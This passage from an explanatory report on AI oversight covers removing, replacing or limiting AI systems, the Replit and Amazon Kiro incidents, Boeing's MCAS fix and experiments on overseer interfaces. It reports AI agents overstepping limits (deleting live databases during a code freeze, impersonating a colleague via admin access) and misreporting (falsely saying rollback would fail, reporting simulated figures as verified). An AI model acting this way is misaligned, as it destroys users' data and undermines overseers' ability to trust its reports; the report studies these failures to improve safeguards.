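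These arguments support making overseers responsible for what they could realistically have done, but they do not justify an oversight duty that nobody could perform. Green's demand for evidence is a reasonable way to tell the difference. The person responsible for a decision also does not have to be the one who makes the fix. After the missed bleed, the radiologist can answer for signing off the scan, the hospital for the length of the queue, and the developer for the low score. The incident report should give each of them a specific change to make and a deadline, and state what the hospital will do if the developer misses its deadline.

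## Removing, replacing or limiting the AI function

To act on an incident report, a deployer may need to change the AI system itself by removing it from a decision, replacing it, or limiting what it can do. These options are the top three levels of the hierarchy of controls, but they all have drawbacks, and they fail in ways a deployer can learn to spot.

### Withdrawing the AI

A deployer can stop using an AI system for a decision altogether, or only for the cases where it errs most. Partial withdrawal keeps more of the benefit, but it only works if the risky cases can be identified before the AI processes them. Otherwise, complete withdrawal makes sense. If the head-scan software does badly on patients with metal implants, the hospital needs a reliable record of who has an implant so that it can exclude their scans. A technician who has to tick a box will sometimes forget, so it is better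 for the hospital's own system to exclude these scans automatically.

The main drawback is that people have to do the work themselves again, which takes longer and brings back human errors. If the hospital has used the software for years, its radiologists may also be out of practice.

A growing backlog is one sign that a withdrawal is failing, and a rise in missed bleeds among the excluded scans is a more serious one. Managers should also look for staff who quietly use another AI tool to keep up, because that brings back the hazard without logs or a contract.

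### Replacing it with something safer

The most obvious substitute is a more reliable model, but a lower overall error rate is not enough reason to choose it. Suppose a hospital's current software makes 200 errors a year, 40 of them on emergency scans, and a new product makes 100, 55 of them on emergency scans. The new product makes half as many errors overall but more on the scans where a miss is most dangerous. The hospital can find this out by running both products on the same scans for a few months and keeping the new product's scores hidden from radiologists.

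A simpler tool may be safer than a better model. Replit, a company whose AI agent builds apps for people who may not be programmers, needed a way to transfer changes from a test database to a live one. Thom writes in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that the company chose a deterministic program over one that needs judgement. A deterministic program always gives the same result for the same input, so engineers can test it in advance. It also does less, and Replit's users have to transfer some kinds of database object themselves.

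The deployer can also keep the AI but give it less autonomy, for example by letting the head-scan software sort the reading queue without showing a score. This smaller role can still do harm, because at four minutes a scan, a bleed that the software puts last in a queue of 60 waits almost four hours. Radiologists may also work out that scans near the end of the queue are the ones the software classified as normal and read them less carefully, in which case the AI would again be influencing the diagnosis.

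### Technical limits

**Permission limits** determine which files, databases and accounts an AI agent can change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent had logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Without access to the administration page, the agent could not have renamed the account, however badly it reasoned. But tight permissions also block agents from legitimate work. Staff then ask for wider access, and a growing list of "temporary" permissions that nobody has revoked is a sign that the limit is weakening.

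**Separating test and live systems** lets an agent make mistakes where they do no damage. The separation has to be technical, because agents and their users both mix the two up. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the real one, including years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a similar mix-up by Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, after which backups restored only part of the data. A test environment should therefore hold no password or key that opens the live system.

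**Automatic checks against a trusted source** test whether what the AI assumes is true. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if it had succeeded. It then tried to move a user's files into the missing folder, destroying them one by one. A program that checked that the folder existed before each move would have stopped this at the first file. For lawyers, the equivalent is software that looks up every citation before a filing goes out. Someone has to keep the source current, and an error that appears in both the source and the AI's output will pass the check.

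**Refusal when uncertain** means that the system gives no output when its confidence is below a set threshold. Suppose the head-scan software withholds its score on the 1,000 least certain of 10,000 scans, and these contain 90 of its 200 errors. The other 110 errors remain, all on scans where the software is confident. If an unaided reading takes a minute longer, the refusals also add about 17 hours to radiologists' work. The hospital should track the refusal rate, because a rising rate means the software is helping less, and a sudden drop may mean somebody has lowered the threshold.

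**Reversible actions** limit the harm from an error but do not prevent it. Vanlightly lists several established methods from database design, including a journal of every operation, stored versions that nothing can overwrite, and read-only backups. He also points out that some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that the wrong person has read. Recovery should not depend on the agent, because the fault that caused the damage may also spoil the repair. The agent should also be unable to delete the backups. The only convincing evidence that a backup works is a recent test that restored data from it.

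Deployers keep learning separately how to limit AI agents. In autumn 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent with access to a production server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described a problem with junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A limit that confines an agent to one folder also has to cover the places that links in that folder lead to.

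### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then wrongly told him that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demo, though Lemkin estimated that he lost about 100 hours of working time.

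The code freeze was only an instruction, the equivalent of an administrative control. No technical barrier enforced it, because Replit at the time used one database for previews, testing and live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". In the post, which The Stack quotes, he said the company had begun automatically separating development and live databases "to prevent this categorically". He also promised staging environments for testing changes and, NDTV reports, a planning mode that lets users talk to the agent without risking their code, but he did not propose teaching users to write clearer instructions.

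Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says that the separation became standard for new apps first. Some older apps that users had copied from one another, including their live versions, kept sharing a database with the original until Replit shut these databases down in June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. The agent can still affect the live database, but only when a user publishes an app. Changes it has made to the structure of the test database, such as deleting a column, then carry over to the live one. Replit's software flags changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy to test them on, and waits for the user's approval, so the final safeguard is again a person clicking a button. Replit's *Checkpoints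 and Rollbacks* also describes automatic snapshots of the whole project, including connected databases.

### Amazon's Kiro disruption

In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that shows customers their cloud costs stopped working in one region. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, engineers had reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. The interruption reportedly lasted about 13 hours. The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four Amazon employees.

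Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless users change the setting. Amazon also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

That last point is fair, since a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But excessive permissions are a fault in the system around the engineer, and the most direct fix is a narrower role, even if the result is called user error. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and that the engineers did not need the second approval normally required for such changes.

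Amazon says it introduced "numerous safeguards", but in its own statement it names only mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes the company as also adding staff training. The other safeguards may include narrower permissions, but Amazon has not said so.

A few weeks later Amazon had to explain several outages of its shopping site. It said that only one involved AI, when an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, which again points to a technical weakness. Amazon described its fix as updating "internal guidance". If that means the wiki, Amazon corrected the source of this error, though other pages may be just as old. *Amazon puts humans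 further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers using AI tools.

| Fix | Does it need someone's care or attention? | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: separate test and live databases | No, as long as nobody reconnects them | Engineering |
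| Replit: planning mode | The user has to choose it | Substitution, but optional |
| Replit: snapshots and rollback | Saving is automatic, but someone must notice the damage | Engineering, after the error |
| Replit: approval of structural changes | Yes, though the software points out risky changes | Administrative |
| AWS: mandatory peer review | Yes, even if software makes the review compulsory | Administrative |
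| AWS: staff training | Yes | Administrative |
| Amazon's shopping site: updated guidance | Yes, unless the AI tool is its only reader | Administrative |

On the public record, Replit made the stronger repair. The comparison is not quite even, because Replit had customers to win back and good reason to publicise a technical fix, while Amazon disputed that there was an AI problem. Peer review may also suit AWS better than it would suit Replit's customers, many of whom have no colleague to review their code. But AWS reviewers may have a lot of code to check, since the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Neither company has given figures on whether similar incidents have become rarer.

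### The Boeing 737 MAX

The software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX case was not AI, but the case is relevant because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first relied on pilots to follow a procedure and later required a redesign. The agency gives its account in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

A flight-control function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor, and if the sensor was faulty, it pushed the nose down for no reason. When the pilots corrected this with the switches on the control wheel, MCAS started again five seconds after they let go.

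Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required crews to follow a revised procedure if the fault appeared. The same aircraft had developed the fault on its previous flight, and that crew had switched off the motor that MCAS was driving and landed safely. This gave some support to the FAA's conclusion that an average crew could do the same, but it was only one success, and the next crew to face the fault, on flight 610, had crashed.

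The FAA meant the directive as an interim measure and told Boeing to work on the software. Four months later, before the new software was in service, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which amounted to temporary elimination.

Boeing limited MCAS instead of removing it, because without it the control column would feel lighter in some manoeuvres than the rules allow, and Boeing did not propose a comparable replacement. MCAS now compares two angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the tail further than the pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of MCAS, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

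As part of the repair, Boeing still added or revised eight procedures, and US airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the aircraft again. The training had a different purpose, though, because preventing a crash after a sensor failed no longer depended on how quickly pilots reacted.

The FAA had approved the original design, so its account is not neutral, and its summary does not estimate how many crews the 2018 directive might have helped. The sequence of events is still a reason for caution about temporary fixes. A hospital that tells radiologists to double-check low scores until an update arrives is relying on the same kind of measure. If it could not accept another missed bleed before the update, it should suspend the software for those scans. AI is harder to repair than MCAS because developers often cannot say why a model misread a scan, whereas engineers traced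 the MCAS fault to a particular sensor and rule.

### Where errors enter long agent tasks

When agents work through dozens of steps, it is also difficult to decide where in the task to put the barrier. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six systems in which several AI agents work together, mostly on research questions. For each run, they identified the earliest error that led to the failure and judged which kinds of control could have acted on it.

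The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run. In the runs where the researchers could measure the delay between an error and the visible failure, it typically lasted another 67% of the run. Someone who reviews only the final answer is therefore looking for a mistake that the agents have been building on for most of the task.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, assigned to verify distances to gyms, noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 29 runs an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that kept the false belief.

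| Control | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A task contract that fixes the goal, limits and permitted actions at the start | 67% |
| Checking the agents' beliefs against the actual environment | 43% |
| A rule that stops a run when it stalls | 40% |
| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

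The percentages overlap because several controls could have addressed the same error. Human review was not the most direct control for any run. Recording sources was the most direct for 20 runs, more than any other control, largely because agents had made up a fact or a result in about a quarter of the runs. Software that only stores claims with a source would block many of these fabrications.

Undoing the agents' work by returning them to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have made the same mistake again. Making an agent's actions reversible therefore needs to be combined with correcting whatever misled it.

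The ranking of controls rests on informed judgement, because Wang and colleagues did not rerun any task with a control in place. The AI model Claude made the judgements, and the researchers have not yet measured how closely human readers would agree with them. The figure for human review is especially speculative because the systems had no human overseers. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so the study cannot show which controls would have saved Lemkin's database.

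### How these fixes fail

People get round barriers that slow them down. In a thread on Replit's user forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds them "a little annoying" during rapid development. Others suggest pointing the live app at the development database, and one reports success with a variant. This gives the agent access to live data again, although the company's barrier is still formally in place. A deployer should count such exceptions and find out which task leads to them. If one common task accounts for most of them, making that task easier will protect the barrier better than a reminder would.

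Limiting an AI tool may also remove its benefit. Detroit's searches fell by about 90% after its settlement, and radiologists may stop opening software that rejects half of all scans. That can be acceptable, but the deployer should choose it knowingly and stop paying for a tool that nobody uses.

Barriers can introduce faults of their own. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the agent in charge, which ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled the failures blamed an agent every time. A system that refuses or stops needs a defined next step, such as handing the case to a person, and engineers should test that step as thoroughly as the barrier. Replit's separation created a smaller hazard of this kind, because users who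 rename a column lose its live data unless they confirm the rename when publishing.

Finally, overseers may relax because they know a barrier exists, and under the slip-through formula, the drop in their catch rate can cancel the barrier's benefit. There is little direct evidence of this from AI. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether", and Grigorev blamed himself for over-relying on the agent and letting it carry out changes from start to finish. Both accounts describe trust in the AI itself, not carelessness caused by a safeguard. The simulator experiments give a better reason for concern, because people checked less when an aid had been reliable, and a good barrier makes the output that reaches the overseer more reliable.

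The deployer can reduce this risk by telling overseers which errors the barrier does not stop. A radiologist who is told that the system now blocks untested scan types also needs to know that it still misses small bleeds on ordinary scans. If the barrier leaves the overseer with almost nothing to catch, ending the review duty may be more honest than keeping someone on the rota who can be blamed for the next missed error.

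## Changing what overseers see and when they decide

Some errors will get past any technical limit, so many deployers will keep an overseer. They can redesign the overseer's job, for example by hiding the AI's answer until the overseer has decided, presenting it differently, or sending the overseer fewer cases. Researchers have tested several of these redesigns in randomised experiments. The redesigns often reduced over-reliance, but many also slowed people down or led them to reject more correct advice.

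### Where the redesigns belong in the hierarchy

A forced pause is a borderline case, like the prescription that waits for a pharmacist's check. Suppose the head-scan software shows its score but doesn't accept the radiologist's decision for ten seconds. Even a tired radiologist has to wait, but the wait helps only if the radiologist uses it to look at the scan again. A deployer can therefore expect more from a pause than from a reminder, which people can skip, but less than from a technical block.

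| Redesign | What the software or organisation can guarantee | What still depends on the overseer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The AI's answer stays hidden until the overseer enters one | Making a real judgement, and keeping it if it is right | Mixed |
| Forced pause | The wait | Thinking during the wait | Mixed |
| Disclaimers, highlighting, explanations | They appear on the screen | Reading them and acting on them | Administrative |
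| Agent-review interface | The evidence is easier to find | Opening it and recognising the error | Administrative |
| Fewer approvals | Fewer interruptions | Judging the remaining requests | Administrative, unless software blocks the actions nobody reviews |
| Protected time | A shorter queue | Using the time to check | Administrative |
| Second reader | Another person sees the case | Judging it independently | Administrative |

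### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step in a decision that interrupts quick judgement and pushes people to reason about the case. Doctors used such steps before AI, including checklists and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely evaluate each recommendation, and instead decide whether to follow the AI's advice based on a general impression of the AI.

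In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

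When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people were right 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% with the forcing designs, and 49% without AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost because of the wrong advice. Across all the meals, the designs made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), so people who used them probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. The three designs did not differ reliably from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

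People rated the forcing designs as more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so staff satisfaction is a poor guide to whether such a fix works. The benefit was also uneven. The share of people who got both the ingredient and the replacement right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

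People may also abandon a correct first answer once they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI system gave an assessment that matched the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

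The 74 people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own. Only 32 of them (43%) now gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the people who had started with the AI's assessment, and that difference could be due to chance. Another 10 agreed with the AI, and the other 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt, a compromise between the right answer and the AI's.

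A deployer that uses this fix should therefore save the overseer's first answer and act on disagreements, for instance by sending them to another reader, instead of letting the overseer overwrite the first answer. But the deployer should not treat the first answer as final, because seeing the AI's assessment can also help. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of the people who had seen its assessment judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not.

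### The trial with 70 clinicians

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the order of human and AI judgement with 70 American physicians. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using conventional reference sources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. In both groups the AI could also summarise where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

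The physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis from the start scored 85%. The three-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

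This is limited evidence against deciding first, because the AI alone averaged 87% and following it was usually a good idea. Everett and colleagues did not insert errors into its advice, and the physicians' scores don't show which order would help them catch more errors. The trial is better evidence about the drawbacks of deciding first when the AI is good. Among physicians who followed the instructions, those who answered first also took about a minute and a half longer per case (723 seconds versus 631).

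Physicians in the trial who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI seems to have copied some of them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. A second opinion that repeats the first is worth little, so the software should generate the AI's answer before it receives the overseer's. Software that calculates its score only from the image does not have this problem.

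Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a debiasing exercise on doctors, without any AI involved. The doctors believed it helped them, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

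### Forced pauses

A pause takes less work than a full first answer, and software can apply it only when over-reliance is likely. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) did this in *Adjust for Trust* by asking people to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after every question. In one of their studies, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

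They tested pauses on members of the public. Each group had about 30 people, who each answered 30 science questions. Participants answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. If someone's trust was above 8, the software showed the AI's answer, asked them to consider it carefully and made them wait ten seconds before choosing. If trust was below 5, it displayed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before showing the answer, to encourage people to take the advice more seriously.

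The pause at high trust reduced over-reliance and made final answers more accurate. The message at low trust did not help. One likely reason is that the pause gave people time to compare the AI's answer with their own, while the message gave them nothing to evaluate. The message was also untrue, because the AI did no extra thinking. The two measures differed in timing and in the user's level of trust, so the experiment doesn't show that a wait before the answer is always useless. Buçinca's 30-second wait also came before the advice, but her participants had not yet answered and could use the time to form their own view.

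The method is harder to use at work. Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately estimate trust from people's behaviour, so an employer would have to keep asking people to rate their trust. Their participants also learned the correct answer after every question, but a radiologist often does not learn it. A hospital could instead tie the pause to the type of case, such as low scores on emergency scans, but the study did not test that intervention.

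### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Language models produce long, fluent answers, and developers have tried several ways of marking them as fallible. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compares three of these in an experiment with 400 people. The first was a fixed disclaimer under each answer, beginning "Remember to verify this information". The second highlighted in red or pink the words that the model, GPT-4o, had given a low probability. The third removed the final answer and left only the reasoning, so people had to work out the conclusion themselves.

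Everyone answered each question alone before seeing the advice, so these aids were used in addition to deciding first. The table shows results for difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Aid | Followed wrong advice | Did not follow correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
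| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% |
| Withheld answer | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer both clearly reduced over-reliance. They may also have increased under-reliance, but those increases were not statistically significant. The disclaimer was the only aid with better figures for both over-reliance and under-reliance, and the only one that reliably improved the balance between them. But that improvement was barely significant, and none of the aids improved the balance when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. None made final answers reliably more accurate in either task.

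The drawbacks also differed. The disclaimer added little time. In the bean task, withholding the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice, relative to their first attempt, and some people ignored good advice because they had to do arithmetic to use it. Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. It also marked words to which the model assigned low probability, which are not necessarily the false ones.

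People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had been right to follow or reject the advice. On the logic questions, it rose more when they had chosen wrongly than when they had chosen correctly.

### Why explanations can make over-reliance worse

People often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and do not examine its content, which should help them find the flaw in bad advice. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles that people give language models, cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers.

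Explanations seem to help more when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This suggests that explanations may not help radiologists catch a bleed that the head-scan software missed. The software can outline a bleed it finds, and the radiologist can check that area in seconds, but when it misses one, it has nothing to outline and the radiologist can check only by reading the whole scan.

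Explanations can still prompt useful thought. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that clinicians reflected longer on a decision when they disagreed with a model and were given an explanation. It also warns that an explanation can give a false impression of correctness.

One alternative is to explain why the advice might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason gave people one or two such reasons whenever their trust was high, for example that a case of apparent bronchitis could be something else. This reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10–23%, among both doctors making diagnoses and members of the public answering science questions. When trust was low, showing reasons in favour of the advice reduced under-reliance by 13–31%. Showing either kind of explanation all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made doctors'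 decisions less accurate. Part of the benefit of the supporting explanations may have come from a 15-second wait that the researchers added to make people read them.

Another option is to give only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions among 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting short texts. Both tasks had clear answers that people could check for themselves. A difficult scan may not, and a partial explanation might only leave the radiologist with less information.

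### Helping people review an agent's work

Someone reviewing an AI agent's work may face a record of dozens of steps, screenshots and explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check this record, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. In the first study, 12 people asked the agent, among other things, how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this question gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

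The researchers then tried three kinds of summary on 12 people. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text with linked evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart mainly showed the agent's plan, which can be sensible even if the agent carries out a step incorrectly.

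For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the checklist. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant screenshot and passage in the record. Another 12 people judged some results with this interface and others with the original one.

| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
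| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People recognised wrong answers faster, but the gain in accuracy was too small to be meaningful. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, which is worrying because a confident reviewer has little reason to look again. The checklist may have contributed to this because it relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick.

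A better checklist would tick items based on an independent source, such as the automatic checks that can limit an agent. It should also show what the agent looked for and did not find. Participants asked for this, and it would have revealed that the ticket price was an estimate. The researchers wrote the interface's annotations by hand. In practice, software would have to generate them, which would make the interface harder to build, and the software would make mistakes of its own.

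### Fewer approvals, more time and second readers

A clearer screen helps overseers only if they have time to look at it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades and the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade wrongly.

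Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar measures for agents: asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, grouping related actions so the overseer reviews them together, and adding a second reviewer for actions with serious consequences. They did not test these measures.

**Fewer approvals** give the overseer more time for each one, but the company has to choose carefully which requests to keep. Suppose an agent sends 200 requests a day, 20 of them are wrong, and a hurried overseer catches 30% of those, or six. The company then cuts the number of requests to 40, and the extra time raises the catch rate to 75%. If those 40 include 12 of the errors, the overseer catches nine. If they include only six, the overseer catches four or five, fewer than before. The change helps only if the remaining requests contain more than eight of the 20 errors, or the most harmful ones. If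 the overseer reviews actions in groups, the agent may also have built several steps on a mistake before anyone sees it.

**Protected time** means a shorter queue, breaks or freedom from other duties. Giving the radiologist six minutes per scan instead of four would cut a four-hour shift from 60 scans to 40, and another radiologist would have to read the other 20. More time doesn't guarantee better checking. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the aid that took people longest did not give them the best balance between trusting and rejecting advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful review, since a department that still rewards scans per shift will probably return to its old pace.

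**A second reader** adds little if both readers make the same mistake, so the second radiologist should read the scan without seeing the score or the first reading.

A second radiologist who spends four minutes on each scan needs about 667 hours to read 10,000 scans. If the first radiologist decides before seeing the software's score, the software can send the second radiologist only the scans on which it and the first radiologist disagree. With 600 disagreements, the second reading takes 40 hours. But nobody looks again at a bleed that both the software and the first radiologist missed.

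### Habituation, click-through and slower work

The experiments were too short to show whether these fixes last. Participants answered four questions in the study by Bo and colleagues and 30 in the one by Srinivasan and Thomason, while a radiologist might have 60 scans to review in a single shift. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as people learn to ignore it, and suggest showing one only when errors are especially likely. The weaker results from constant explanations support this selective approach, but it requires a good way to predict errors.

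People can also complete a required step without doing what it is for. A radiologist who has to enter a reading before seeing the AI's score could enter "normal" every time and then copy the AI. Warning signs include first readings that take only a couple of seconds or that the radiologist nearly always changes to match the score.

An interface can also encourage agreement by making it easier than disagreement. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend, and can confirm or change its rating. According to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues, they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the inmates it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. Officials aren't necessarily careless, because many of the other ratings may be right. But in the researchers' imitation of the system, agreeing took one click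 and disagreeing took more. Making both equally easy would take little work, though nobody in these experiments tested whether it helps.

Slower work can undo the benefit of any of these steps. A ten-second pause on each of 60 scans adds ten minutes to a shift, which a department can probably absorb. If deciding first adds a minute per scan, a four-hour queue takes five hours. Unless the hospital shortens the queue, radiologists will have to make up that hour, perhaps by spending less time looking at the images. Limiting the step to the 15 emergency scans would add only 15 minutes.

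## Specifying the training and checking that the fix worked

Few fixes make training unnecessary. A radiologist with a shorter queue and a clearer screen still has to know where the software tends to fail. The hospital therefore has to decide whether to include training in its fix, specify what the course must cover, and measure whether overseers catch more errors afterward.

### When training belongs in the fix

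Training is a suitable fix when the investigation found that the overseer lacked a skill or did not know a procedure.

A hospital can check for a lack of skill by giving the radiologist a dozen scans with similar small bleeds, in a quiet room, with plenty of time and no AI score. If the radiologist misses several, practice in reading such scans should help. If they find nearly all of them, the queue, the phone or the low score more likely caused the miss. Knowledge of procedures is easier to check. The hospital can ask the radiologist to show how they would overrule the software or report a fault, and teach them in a few minutes if they don't know.

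Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links, and many employers test their staff with harmless imitations. Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, concluded that even the most susceptible employees fall for these emails because of a lack of attention rather than a lack of knowledge, and that making training compulsory does not help.

Overseers also need training when an update changes which errors the system makes. This applies to everyone who uses the software, including people who have never missed an error.

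Training can also serve as a temporary measure until a stronger fix is ready.

### A minimum specification

An action such as "retrain staff on the AI tool" is too vague to check. The table gives a minimum specification that a hospital could write into its incident report. The reasons for its items come from research in several fields, including simulator experiments and phishing studies, but nobody has tested the whole specification on people who oversee AI.

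| Requirement | For the head-scan software | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on this system's real failures | Scans that the software got wrong, from this hospital or others | Overseers learn which outputs deserve suspicion |
| Missed problems and false alarms | Bleeds that got a low score, and healthy scans that got a high one | In simulators, practice with one kind of failure did not help with the other |
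| Correct outputs as well | At least half of the practice scans | People who see only failures may learn to reject everything |
| Feedback on every case | The right answer, and the part of the scan that shows it | In ordinary work, radiologists may never learn that they missed a bleed |
| Refreshers | A few new cases every month or two, and after each update | The effects of training fade |
| Time | A course in working hours, and a shorter queue if the new habit is slower | Staff skip training, and abandon habits, that they have no time for |

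If half of the practice scans contain an AI error but the software is wrong only 2% of the time, the trainer should tell radiologists the real error rate, or they may become too suspicious of the software. The hospital should also keep some of the software's failures out of the course so that it can later test whether radiologists can catch errors they have not seen before.

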